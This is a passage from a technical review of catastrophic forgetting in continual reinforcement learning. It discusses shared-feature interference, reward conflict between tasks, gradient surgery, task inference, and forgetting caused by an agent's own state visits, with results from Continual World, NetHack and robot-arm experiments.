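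Lan and colleagues take the head weights out of the sum, which is not exact, but their argument does not depend on it. The first sum comes from training the head, and the second comes from training the trunk. A unit can output zero and still have a steep slope, as tanh does at zero. Such a unit looks inactive, but an update can still change its weights and so its future output. Sparse features therefore do not remove the trunk's share of the interference.

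The consequence is stronger when tasks have separate heads, a case Lan and colleagues do not discuss. Such tasks share no head weights, so the first sum is zero whether or not the features are sparse. The second sum remains, with uᵢ² replaced by the product of the two tasks' head weights for that unit. In an agent like those in Continual World, making the last layer's features sparse would not by itself change this second sum. It would shrink if few units had a non-zero slope for both tasks.

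Lan and colleagues designed a unit, called "elephant", whose output and slope are both small for most inputs. Its function is h / (1 + |x/a|ᵈ), a bump of height h whose width depends on a. For large d, the bump is flat on top and nearly zero outside, with slopes only at its two edges. They first trained networks on a sine curve, one point at a time from left to right, showing each point only once. The elephant network's test error was about a hundred times lower than that of the others, including a network with sparse features alone, which did only slightly better than ordinary networks. When they then changed the target at a single point, the elephant network's curve changed mainly near that point, while an ordinary network with ReLU units changed its whole curve.

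DQN agents using the elephant activation function were tested on four small control tasks with replay buffers of 32 to 10,000 samples. They kept most of their performance with small buffers, while agents using any of the other five functions dropped sharply. The elephant agents also outperformed the others on ten Atari games with a buffer of a million samples, and their gradients from different samples had dot products close to zero throughout training.

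Each of these reinforcement-learning experiments uses a single task, so they support the account of interference but do not show that the function would preserve an arm's ability to hammer while it learns to push. The right amount of overlap also depends on the problem. The best width was about 0.1 for the game Battlezone and about 1.2 for Q*bert, and Lan and colleagues have no principled way to choose it in advance.

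### Giving each task its own network

A more direct test of the overlap explanation is to remove the sharing and see whether performance improves. Schiewer and Wiskott (2021) ran this test in *Modular Networks Prevent Catastrophic Interference in Model-Based Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learn to predict their environment and then plan with the predictions. One agent had a single prediction network for all tasks, while the other had a separate network for each task and a classifier to choose between them. Both agents had the same total number of weights. The single network also learned to identify the task, so neither agent had more information.

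The comparison between a single shared network and separate networks covered three tasks in a simple grid and two in a 3D game. The shared network confused the tasks and produced worse plans, while separate networks improved the results notably. The training data came from random actions, so neither agent's behaviour could influence what it learned from. The networks also trained on all the tasks at once, so the harm did not come from a lack of old data. Sharing alone was enough to cause it, at least in a network of limited size.

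The experiment is an indirect test of forgetting because the networks were not trained in sequence. Both agents also used the same image encoder, so only the prediction networks were separate. The experiment also concerns models of the environment, and Schiewer and Wiskott note that sharing a policy network commonly helps agents without such models.

### Measuring how features drift

If the shared feature extractor is responsible for the forgetting, its features for old observations should change during later training. Researchers have recently begun to measure this change directly, but several of their measures can be misleading.

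Similarity between two models' weights is a poor guide to whether their tasks interfere. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the full weights of models fine-tuned on different tasks, found cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95 (1 means the same direction), and interpreted them as a sign of interference. But large networks that start from the same weights will stay similar whether or not their tasks interfere. In the two-weight example, the weights have a similarity of 0.89 to the original ones after the harmful training on B, and 0.32 after the harmless version.

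A good way to measure how later training changes a network's features is to feed it the same old observations before and after that training and compare the results. *Learning New Tasks via Reusable Skills* (2026) did this with recorded demonstrations for two robot policies, one trained simply on one task after another and one that used modular experts. The sequential policy's features for images and instructions drifted 1.4 times as far as the modular policy's. In the features near the output, which determine the actions, the sequential policy's drift was 5.7 times as large for the next action and 6.9 times as large for the average over a planned series of actions. The modular policy's movements also changed less when its versions from before and after the later training started from identical simulator states.

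Features near the output also drift when a network trains on a single problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) broke a language model's activity into a fixed dictionary of features. Over one run of reinforcement learning, the overlap between the features active in the original and trained models fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 in the sixth layer and 0.060 in the twenty-seventh.

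In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) measured this damage in a reinforcement-learning agent that learned four small grid tasks in turn and kept all its old data in the buffer. Nijjer passed observations from old tasks through the final encoder and checked how strongly the old policy still preferred its former actions. The margin of preference was still +4.5 and +2.7 for two of the tasks, but it had fallen to −0.25 for the least stable one, so the policy no longer preferred its former actions there. When Nijjer froze an actor and kept training the encoder, the actor lost almost all of its skill. Each experiment had only three runs, in simple environments.

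*ACCRUE* (2026) reports that a robot agent retained less when its image encoder changed between tasks than when it stayed fixed. But the two versions also used different encoders, so the change between tasks may not be the only reason.

Even a perfect measure of drift would not measure forgetting. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a common measure, centred kernel alignment, to track a pretrained robot policy's features for a task as the policy learns later tasks. It compares the pattern of similarities between observations before and after training, and returns 1 if the pattern is the same. Suppose task A in the two-weight network had several inputs of different sizes along the first axis. Training on B would double the feature for every input, which leaves the pattern unchanged and the alignment at 1, but the network would get all of them wrong with its old head.

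Features can also drift without causing forgetting. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained networks on sequences of image and memory tasks, without reinforcement learning, using methods that protect old skills. The networks' internal features kept changing, but memory of old tasks stayed stable as long as the rest of the network could adjust. When Si and Qin tied old features to their original values during rehearsal, drift decreased, but the networks became worse at learning later tasks.

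## What happens when tasks reward different actions in the same situation?

Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, left and right. Task A gives a reward of +1 for left and −1 for right, and task B does the reverse. A policy that goes left with probability p gets an average reward of 2p − 1 on A and 1 − 2p on B. These always add up to zero, so whatever the policy gains on one task it loses on the other, even with a larger network or a complete store of old data. To do well on both, the agent has to know which task is running, so that it can go left on A and right on B and get +1 on each.

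If the agent trains on A and then on B, its score on A falls from +1 to −1, which looks exactly like catastrophic forgetting. Replaying old data would not solve this. If a fraction q of every training batch comes from A and the policy goes left with probability p, the average reward is (2q − 1)(2p − 1). The best policy therefore always goes left when A supplies more than half of the data and always goes right when it supplies less. With equal shares, every policy does equally well, and a critic without task information can't tell the actions apart because its estimates for both settle at 0, the average of +1 and −1.

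If a single weight sets p in the one-state example, the two tasks' gradients are equal in size and opposite in sign whatever the weight's value. Each step that improves B therefore harms A by the same amount, and no value of the weight satisfies both tasks. The two-weight network that forgot task A could have met both tasks' targets, 1 for A and 3 for B, with the weights w = (1, 2), but training on B alone ended at different weights.

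### Separating conflict from forgetting

When two tasks reward different actions in the same situation, no single model can do well on both. *Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021; published at AAAI 2022) distinguishes this incompatibility from forgetting and calls it "interference". This report calls it reward conflict, because "interference" also covers damage between tasks that one network could learn together.

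Their first demonstration uses supervised learning. Each image contains two handwritten digits, one at the top left and one at the bottom right. Task 1 is to name the top digit and task 2 the bottom one, so the same images have different correct answers. They trained a network with a single head on the two tasks in turn, using two established methods to prevent forgetting, EWC and gradient episodic memory (GEM). GEM keeps some old examples and adjusts each new gradient so that it does not raise the loss on them. The network still forgot the first task almost completely. With a separate head for each task, it learned both.

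In reinforcement learning, two tasks can differ only in their reward function. For example, a robot may have to open a kitchen drawer in one task and close the same drawer in the next. Supervised benchmarks rarely contain such conflicts, because a new task usually brings new classes and therefore new images, so one network can choose the right output from the image alone. Sequences of Atari games also avoid the conflict, since every game looks different.

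### OWL: one head per task and a way to choose

Kessler and colleagues propose OWL, a method whose Q-network has a shared trunk and a separate linear head for each task. An EWC penalty protects the trunk. The agent empties its replay buffer at every task switch, so old rewards never mix with new ones. During training the agent receives a signal when a new task begins, but at test time it gets no task label.

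OWL chooses a head with a bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options by trying them and keeping score. At each step it draws a head at random according to the current scores, takes the action that head rates highest, and compares the reward with the head's prediction. The better the prediction, the more the head's score rises, so OWL uses the reward to identify the task as well as to measure success. The algorithm divides each increase by the probability of choosing that head, to compensate for trying some heads less often.

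Kessler and colleagues first tested OWL on a pendulum. They replaced the usual reward, which favours holding the pendulum upright at 0°, with two tasks that favour +90° and −90°. They trained on each task three times, switching every 20,000 steps. An agent with one network and one buffer for both tasks learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, which is halfway between the goals and wrong for both. When OWL was told which task it faced, it performed about as well as two separate policies, and it did almost as well when it had to choose the head itself.

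Their harder test used small mazes. A wall with one opening crosses each maze, and the agent sees only a small patch of its surroundings, so two mazes can look identical at the start. The agents trained on five mazes in turn, three times over, with 750,000 steps each time. In a second set, two of the five mazes were of a different type, with a locked door. These are the success rates over ten runs:

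| Agent | Five wall mazes | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| One head, all old data in one buffer | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Separate heads, all old data in separate buffers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| OWL, told the task | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| OWL, choosing the head itself | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| OWL without EWC, told the task | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The agents in the top two rows both keep data from every task, so missing data cannot explain the gap between their scores of 0.01 and 0.99. Most of the gap probably comes from reward conflict, which separate heads remove. Without the old data, the agent with separate heads scores 0.45 instead of 0.99. This drop is forgetting, because the agent still has the right head, and EWC recovers part of it. The conflict in these mazes is only partial, because an agent that walks up to the wall can see whether the opening is there. The one-head agent solved some mazes in some runs, with an upper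 quartile of 0.61 on the wall mazes.

The evidence for the bandit itself is weaker. An agent that picked one of OWL's heads at random at every step also did well. The bandit beat random choice on the wall mazes with a p-value of 0.06, which Kessler and colleagues call statistically significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. On the mixed set, there was no significant difference. Always choosing the head that predicted the highest value failed. The method also depends on rewards of similar size, because a head from a task with rare rewards makes small prediction errors by default, and the bandit could choose it too often.

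Telling an agent which task it is performing removes the conflict between tasks but does not prevent forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues tested a version of their robot agent with a single shared head and the task's identity as an extra input. With plain sequential training on ten tasks, its forgetting score was 0.68, against 0.74 for the agent with separate heads. Both agents had the information to tell hammering from pushing, but both lost most of their skill at hammering.

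### Conflicts that cover only part of a task

Two tasks rarely reward different actions in every situation. Meta-World, the suite of fifty simulated robot tasks from which Continual World takes its own, builds its rewards from common parts such as reaching, grasping and pushing. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) uses these tasks to study agents that receive no task label. The first version of the paper describes three door tasks, which are grasping the handle, opening the door and closing it. All three begin with the same reach and grasp. Opening and closing require opposite movements, a pull and a push, only once the gripper holds the handle.

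Learning to open a door should help the agent reach the handle when it later learns to close the door, but harm what it does next. If the agent can no longer open the door after learning to close it, it may have kept nine tenths of the movement and reversed only the last tenth. Separate output heads can resolve this conflict by mapping the same features to different actions, but the shared trunk still has to provide features that work for both tasks.

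### Rewards of different size

Tasks can also compete when their rewards differ in size. In the one-state example, let B pay +10 and −10 instead of +1 and −1. With equal data from both tasks, the expected total reward becomes 9(1 − 2p), so training drives p to 0. The agent then earns 10 on B and −1 on A because B's larger rewards outweigh A's.

Even when separate heads remove the conflict between actions, differences in reward size still affect the shared trunk. Suppose two critic heads with equal weights both start with estimates of 0, and the true values are 1 for the first task and 10 for the second. With a squared-error loss, the second task's gradient in the trunk is ten times as large, so the features adapt mainly to that task.

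Rewarding different actions in the same situation seems to hold back multi-task training on Continual World. When Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on all ten tasks at once, its average success was 0.51 (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.53). With PopArt, a method that rescales each task's value targets to a similar size, it rose to 0.65 (0.63 to 0.67). The agents had data from every task throughout training, so forgetting cannot explain the low scores.

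Even 0.65 is well below what an agent can reach on these tasks one at a time. The scores of plain sequential training on the ten-task sequence imply an average of about 0.84 at the end of training on each task. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that learning in sequence helps here because the critic has to represent only one task's values at a time. Multi-task training is a poor upper limit for a continual learner on this benchmark, though many papers treat it as the limit. A method that matches it may still fall short of what the network can do.

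### Gradient surgery

In multi-task training, an agent can compare the gradients of different tasks directly. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90° (a negative dot product). They argue that conflict alone is harmless, because the summed gradient still leads downhill on the summed loss. Conflict hurts learning when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply. The larger gradient then dominates the update, and a step of ordinary size helps its task less, and harms the other task more, than expected from the gradients alone.

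Their remedy, projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad), changes the gradients before the step. If g_A and g_B conflict, it replaces g_A with

g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B

and does the same for g_B with the roles reversed. Each gradient loses the component that points against the other, and gradients that agree stay as they are. With more than two tasks, the method works through the others in random order.

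For example, let g_A = (1, 1) and g_B = (−3, 1), whose dot product is −2. Their sum is (−2, 2). Its dot product with g_A is 0, so a small step against this sum improves B and leaves A unchanged. PCGrad changes g_A to (0.4, 1.2) and g_B to (−2, 2), which sum to (−1.6, 3.2). The dot product of this new sum with g_B is still 8, and with g_A it is 1.6, so a small step now improves A, and B improves as much as before.

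Yu and colleagues combined PCGrad with SAC on Meta-World. A single network learned all ten tasks in one set and about 70% of the full fifty. SAC without PCGrad learned fewer than half of the tasks in each set, whether or not it had separate heads. Separate agents for each task eventually did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the ten tasks and 15 million more on the fifty. Changing both the direction and the size of the gradients worked better than changing only the direction, and much better than changing only the size.

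One network solved all ten tasks, so the tasks were compatible even though their gradients conflicted. The conflicts came from the path that training took through the weights, and a different path avoided much of the damage. Yu and colleagues also followed two tasks, reaching and pressing a button, through the first 100 iterations. Conflicts between gradients of very unequal size were common until the agent began to learn the second task, then became rarer.

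Gradient surgery (PCGrad) can't resolve a true reward conflict. Yu and colleagues prove that for two tasks with convex losses, PCGrad reaches either the best solution or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. At such a point the projected gradients are zero, so learning stops. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. But in the one-state example, the gradients are exactly opposite everywhere, so the agent would never move from its starting policy.

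*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) also questions PCGrad in ordinary cases, pointing out that it has no clear objective that each step improves and that it depends heavily on the random order of the projections. The paper concludes that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right. PCGrad also needs the gradients of all tasks at once, which an agent that learns in sequence does not have. Continual World includes A-GEM, a related method for sequential learning that projects each new gradient against one from stored old data. It finished at 0.07, hardly better than the 0.05 of plain sequential training.

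### Working out the task from experience

An agent without a task label can sometimes infer the task during an episode. If an episode of the one-state example lasts ten steps and the agent remembers each reward, it can go left once and identify the task from the reward, which is +1 or −1. It earns 0 on average for the first step and 1 for each of the other nine, so it averages 9 out of a possible 10 across the two tasks. An agent that forgets each reward immediately averages 0. Remembering the current episode therefore helps in this example, although storing old training data does not.

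Caccia and colleagues built an agent called 3RL on this principle. It adds a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, to both the actor and the critic of SAC. This network condenses recent states, actions and rewards into a vector that the actor and critic receive along with the current state. 3RL also replays old data, and in its main version at least 20% of each batch comes from the current task.

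The experimenters compared 3RL with other agents on the ten tasks of Continual World and on a new sequence of twenty Meta-World tasks with half as many steps per task. 3RL scored highest on both, ahead of agents that received the task label or had a separate head for each task. On the twenty tasks, it was also the only method that matched a version of itself trained on all the tasks at once.

One explanation is that the recurrent network reduces conflict between tasks. Across methods and runs, success correlated at −0.75 with gradient conflict, measured as the spread of gradients within a batch rather than the angle between them. It correlated at −0.81 with the instability of value estimates during training. Caccia and colleagues ruled out some alternatives. The recurrent network did not help agents that learned a single task, and networks with more weights did not do better. The weights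 did not change less during training, so 3RL was not simply protecting old weights.

Still, a correlation across a handful of methods cannot show that less conflict caused the better scores. 3RL also keeps old data as well as inferring the task, so its success doesn't separate the effect of reward conflict from that of forgetting. The limit it matched was low, too, since in the first version's experiments Caccia and colleagues found that the continual learners mastered only four of the ten Continual World tasks.

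A synthetic benchmark in the later version isolates the conflict better. The agent moves through a space where the reward has a single peak, and the peak's location differs between tasks. Movement works the same way throughout, so the tasks differ only in their rewards. Over tens of thousands of runs with varied settings, the recurrent agent ranked above agents with a task label when the space had many dimensions or training was short. Caccia and colleagues argue that in such cases it is easier to learn how to adapt than to memorise each task. But among the best-tuned runs no method stood out, so the recurrent agent's main advantage was that it worked over a wider range of settings.

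### Do similar tasks interfere more?

Theoretical work on supervised learning suggests that an agent forgets most when the new task is moderately similar to the old one, rather than very different from it. Graham (2023) reviews this work in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's dissertation posted online in 2026. In 2021, Lee and colleagues studied the effect of task similarity with a teacher-student setup, in which a fixed "teacher" network produces the correct answers and a "student" network learns to match them. Each task has its own teacher, so experimenters can control how similar the tasks are. The student forgot most at intermediate similarity, the same pattern that *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) had found.

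A rough calculation shows why partly similar tasks could interfere most. As before, a step on a new task changes the old task's output in proportion to the tasks' overlap and the error on the new task. Suppose the overlap is c and the error is proportional to 1 − c. The damage is then proportional to c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.5. It is zero for unrelated tasks (c = 0), which share nothing, and for identical tasks (c = 1), which require no change.

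Reward conflict breaks this pattern because the two quantities no longer vary together. In the one-state example, the inputs overlap completely and the tasks reward opposite actions, so both factors are as large as they can be. Whether two tasks are similar therefore depends on what is compared, since tasks can look alike and reward opposite actions.

Graham studied this question in reinforcement learning with an agent that has no neural network. The agent moves along the connections of a graph and must reach a goal node in as few steps as possible. It earns 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and learns by Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state in a table. Graham generated graphs in three sizes and changed their connections by shifting some of the points that define them by varying amounts. In each of 100 trials, an agent trained for 2,500 episodes on the original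 graph, then for 2,500 on an altered one, and then tried the original again.

The same table served both graphs, and training on the second graph kept updating the entries learned on the first, so any forgetting occurred without shared features. A table has a separate entry for each observation, but tasks that use the same observations update the same entries. With Graham's learning rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of an entry's old value, so only about 12% remains after twenty updates. The goal and the reward were the same in both graphs, so this is not strictly reward conflict, but it has the same effect because a turn that leads to a shortcut in one graph may lead away from it in the other.

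Graham found no statistically significant evidence that similarity affects forgetting on its own, and suggests that its effect depends on graph size. On the two smaller sizes, average forgetting was high for the most similar graphs, about half as high at intermediate similarity, and higher again for the most different graphs, which is roughly the reverse of the teacher-student result. On the largest graphs, average forgetting was flat across similarity levels.

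The measurements are too noisy to be strong evidence against the theory. Graham defined forgetting as the absolute difference between the path lengths before and after training on the second graph, so an agent that improved on the original graph also counts as having forgotten. Path lengths also vary a lot by chance, because the agent chose its actions partly at random during the test. With Graham's settings, an agent that has learned the right values and is twenty steps from the goal would move towards it only about 1.3 times as often as away from it. Two tests of an unchanged table could therefore give very different path lengths, and the difference would be counted as forgetting. Graham also notes that very similar and very different graphs were rare in the sample and that the similarity measure was indirect. It compared the graphs' geometry, while the agent responds only to their connections.

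## How does an agent's own behaviour make it forget?

In the sequences described so far, the experimenter removed the old data by switching tasks, but an agent's own behaviour can also remove it while the task stays fixed. Suppose a simulated arm can already hammer but cannot push, and in every episode it must push a block aside to reach the hammer. At first it fails to move the block, so all its experience comes from trying to push. Training on that experience changes the shared trunk and makes the arm worse at hammering. By the time it can move the block, it may no longer be able to use the hammer.

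An agent's policy determines which states it visits, and those states supply the data used to update the policy. Each update improves behaviour in the visited states but also alters behaviour elsewhere through the shared weights. If behaviour gets worse in states the agent no longer visits, its reward doesn't fall, so training doesn't correct the damage. If the agent needs the damaged skill to reach those states, it also becomes less likely to return to them.

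The kernel K(x, x′), which measures how much an update on one input changes the output on another, makes the missing correction visible. Let d(s) be the share of the agent's visits that go to state s. The average change in the network's output at state x is then

change in f(x) ≈ −η × Σ d(s) × (slope of the loss at s) × K(x, s)

The term for s = x corrects mistakes at x, and its weight is d(x). When the agent stops visiting x, this term disappears, but updates from the other states still affect x. In ordinary supervised learning, d depends only on the dataset, so a model that gets worse on some examples still trains on them just as often.

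In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied how an agent's own behaviour makes it forget useful skills it started with. They divide a task's states into CLOSE states, which the agent easily reaches from the start, and FAR states, which it can reach only through CLOSE. They measure success only on the new task, so forgetting matters to them because it wastes the earlier training.

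They describe two ways the problem can arise. In a state coverage gap, the agent performs well on FAR but never learned CLOSE, like the arm that can hammer but not push. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly faulty copy of one that does well everywhere. Its small errors on CLOSE add up, so it seldom reaches FAR, and its skill on FAR decays while training corrects the errors on CLOSE.

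### Two states and one weight

Their smallest example has two states. The agent starts in s₀, the CLOSE state, and moves to s₁, the FAR state, with probability θ. Once there, it stays with probability f = 2|θ − 0.5|, so a single weight controls behaviour in both states. Moving to s₁ pays 1, and so does each step the agent stays there. Remaining in s₀ pays 0, and falling back from s₁ to s₀ pays −1. With γ = 0.9, the value of the starting state is

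V(s₀) = 10 × [θ − 0.9θ(1 − f)] / [1 − 0.9f + 0.9θ]

An agent that learned only in s₁ starts at θ = 0. It would stay in s₁ forever if placed there, but it never leaves s₀. The best policy has θ = 1 and a value of 10. The last column below shows the value if a separate weight kept f at 1:

| θ, chance of moving to s₁ | f, chance of staying in s₁ | Value | Value if f stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
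| 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 | 5.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.77 | 7.69 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.34 | 9.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 3.37 | 9.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Gradient ascent on the value starts at θ = 0 and stops at θ = 0.11, where the value is 2.22. To reach 10, it would have to pass through worse policies first. At the beginning the agent rarely reaches s₁, so its growing tendency to fall back has little effect on the value, and the weight moves anyway. With separate weights, the value rises to 10. The calculation uses exact gradients, so neither noise nor a shortage of samples causes the failure.

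A second version represents the imperfect cloning gap. Staying in s₀ now gives a reward of 0.99, falling back gives 0, and f depends on θ in a different way. The best policy still has θ = 1 and a value of 10. A slightly imperfect copy, at θ = 0.95, starts with a value of 9.58, and training moves it away from the best policy to θ = 0.08, where its value is 9.93. A copy at 0.98 would have returned to 1. This illustrates forgetting less strongly, because the agent ends close to the best value and has lost only its tendency to go to s₁, where it still stays with probability 0.996.

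In the third toy problem, an agent walks along a line to fetch an apple and then walks home, and it has already learned the way back. It observes −c on the way out and c on the way back, and the log-odds of stepping right are w × observation + b. An update that makes it step right on the way out changes w and b in proportion to −c and 1, so it changes the log-odds on the way back in proportion to 1 − c². The interference is almost complete when c is small and vanishes at c = 1. In the experiments, agents forgot more when c was small. They also forgot more when the apple was further away, because they took longer to reach it and start practising the way back.

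### A dungeon, a temple and a robot arm

NetHack is a game of dungeon exploration and combat in which the levels differ in every run. The policy was pre-trained by behavioural cloning, which is supervised training to copy recorded actions, on 115 billion steps played by AutoAscend, a hand-written program. It scored 5,218, a record for a neural network at the time, but it rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend went much deeper. Wołczyk and colleagues treat the first level as CLOSE and the deeper ones as FAR, and classify this as an imperfect cloning gap.

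They fine-tuned the policy with a version of PPO, alone or with one of three protections. One is EWC, and the other two penalise the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how far the probabilities of their actions differ. Kickstarting applies this penalty on the states the agent currently visits, and cloning applies it on stored states, here from AutoAscend's games. These are averages over 1,000 games from the end of each run:

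| Agent | Score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed so much of the pre-trained skill that the agent finished below one that had never had it. With kickstarting, the agent doubled the earlier record. The penalties against forgetting may not explain the whole gap, because the runs that used them also omitted the usual bonus for random actions. The penalties are also not enough on their own, since in earlier work agents trained from scratch scored only 2,090 with kickstarting and 2,809 with cloning.

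To test FAR states directly, the experimenters saved games at the point where AutoAscend first entered level 4 or Sokoban, a side branch with box-pushing puzzles, and had each agent continue from there. Kickstarting and cloning consistently improved results on level 4, and EWC did so for a while. Sokoban gives no immediate reward, and the plain agent forgot how to play it. Kickstarting also struggled to preserve this skill because its agent did not visit Sokoban early in training, while the cloned agent kept rehearsing it from stored games. In full games, though, only the kickstarted agents made any progress in Sokoban, and they made very little. The cloned agents probably seldom reached it.

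Montezuma's Revenge is a game of connected rooms where rewards are rare. In one experiment, an agent trained only on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then played the whole game from Room 1, which creates a state coverage gap. In Room 7 tests throughout fine-tuning, the plain agent's success rate fell considerably while it practised the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover at around 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its original level. Agents with cloning or EWC kept a stable success rate in Room 7. In the full game, the cloned agent began to outperform the plain one at about 20 million steps too, when the preserved skill became useful. Agents first trained from three other rooms showed a similar early drop, which cloning prevented for all but Room 14.

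In the robot experiment, an arm must hammer, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall in one episode. Before training on the full sequence, the arm had learned the last two tasks to 100% success but had never practised the first two. It used SAC with a separate head for each stage, so, as in Continual World, the forgetting of the last two stages must have come through the shared trunk. The agent trained with behavioural cloning completed all four stages in 80% of attempts, or about 95% per stage if the stages were equally hard and independent. Plain fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch.

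The longer the arm spent on unfamiliar tasks, the less its old skills helped. Wołczyk and colleagues placed one to four unknown tasks before the known ones and measured forward transfer on pushing around the wall:

| Unknown tasks first | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

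The confidence interval for plain fine-tuning includes zero in every row. The most informative control reversed the order, putting the two known tasks before the unknown ones. The arm then practised its old skills from the first episode, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the methods that protect against forgetting, or slightly better. The tasks and pre-training were unchanged, so the earlier forgetting happened because the agent reached the familiar states late.

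The old skill disappeared gradually. The experimenters recorded the pre-trained policy pushing around the wall and measured how probable its actions were under the fine-tuned policy. After 100,000 steps, the fine-tuned policy still gave the right actions high probability in part of the state space, but its success rate was already zero. After 500,000 steps, the probabilities had collapsed everywhere. They never fully recovered, even when the arm relearned the task, so it had found a different solution. Larger networks did not reliably forget less, although they did in some supervised learning studies.

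### Where to hold the old policy in place

In a state coverage gap, the old policy's actions on CLOSE are nearly arbitrary because it never learned what to do there. Kickstarting penalises departures from those actions in the states the agent has to learn, and it failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and on the robot. Cloning on stored FAR states keeps the old skill but leaves the agent free to change on CLOSE. In an imperfect cloning gap, the old policy is a decent guide almost everywhere, so kickstarting is useful from the first step and continues to apply as the agent moves deeper. Under kickstarting, however, the agent can lose a skill such as Sokoban long before it gets there.

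A similar choice arises with large robot models. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model with PPO. One version penalised the KL divergence from a frozen policy, trained on demonstrations, in the states the agent visited. Another also trained the agent to copy the demonstrations. After 1 million steps, the first version succeeded 93% of the time in familiar scenes and the second 91%, compared with 75% for plain PPO, which needed 2 million steps to reach 92%. In unfamiliar scenes, the first version succeeded 77% of the time and the second 74%.

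This fits the pattern, since the demonstrations covered the whole task from its start, but the differences are small and most settings had only two training runs. It is also weak evidence about forgetting, because the frozen policy was better than the model the agents started from, so the agents were partly learning a new skill from the penalty. When Poyarkov and colleagues started PPO from the frozen policy, with no penalty, success rose from 82% to 87% rather than collapsing. The model's pretrained weights stayed frozen in all these runs, which may have limited forgetting.

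In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for agents that first learn from a fixed dataset and then practise in the environment. The agent should stay close to either the pre-trained policy or the dataset, whichever has the higher average return. The rule correctly predicted the better approach in 45 of 63 settings and predicted the opposite of the result in 3. It was right in 43 of the 55 settings where the two returns clearly differed, but in only 2 of the 8 where they were about equal.

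### When an agent copies itself

When agents lose access to their original dataset, their performance often collapses as soon as they begin to practise. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses "unlearning" for a drop from which the agent may recover and "forgetting" for a loss that makes recovery nearly impossible. In a simulated kitchen, two standard methods fell to nearly 0% success and never recovered. A third, CalQL, fell and recovered but hardly improved on its starting level.

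The critic's errors followed the same loop, staying small on the new data it trained on and growing on the old data it no longer used. CalQL and CQL, one of the other two methods, train the critic to give low values to actions missing from the dataset. When such an agent begins to practise, it encounters these actions, and their low values enter the targets for the new states. The estimates then spiral downwards, and the policy deteriorates before they recover.

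Zhou and colleagues interrupted the spiral by having the frozen policy collect 5,000 steps of data before training began. Without this warm-up, the same agent did worse or varied much more between runs. The warm-up also worked better than the same number of samples from the original dataset, which suggests that the critic needed data from the states the policy visits. A real robot arm improved from 13 to 20 successful peg insertions out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. *FORCE* (2026) also uses a warm-up stage to prevent the "cold-start" collapse of robot models.

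*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) measured more steps of the loop. Its main agents have a generative model that proposes several actions for each state and a critic that helps choose among them. During pre-training, the generative model learns to imitate a dataset. If it keeps imitating after the dataset is gone, it can copy only the agent's own recent behaviour.

Within 100,000 steps, the model's errors on held-out actions from the original dataset rose sharply. Its proposed actions became less varied, and the agent visited a narrower range of states. The critic then became worse at telling states in successful attempts from those in unsuccessful ones. The imitation loss does not train the critic directly, so Islam and colleagues conclude that the data it learned from caused the damage. That inference is strict only for critics that learn from stored actions,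 because a worse policy can also harm the critic directly when the critic's target includes the policy's next action.

Freezing the generative model while the critic kept learning broke the loop. The timing mattered, as these final success rates on two tasks show:

| When imitation stopped | Moving two cubes | Ant-like robot playing soccer |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| After 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
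| After 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| After 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never (1 million steps) | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Making the imitation loss ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse. Freezing was also not enough for agents whose policy could represent only one cluster of actions per state, because the critic then had few real alternatives to choose from.

Imitation protected the NetHack agents but harmed these agents because the two groups copied different things. In NetHack, cloning and kickstarting used a fixed copy of the old policy as the target, so the target could not drift with the agent. *ACCRUE* applies the same principle to a sequence of assembly tasks, where copying the previous actor's outputs on a few stored episodes cut forgetting from 0.409 to 0.068.

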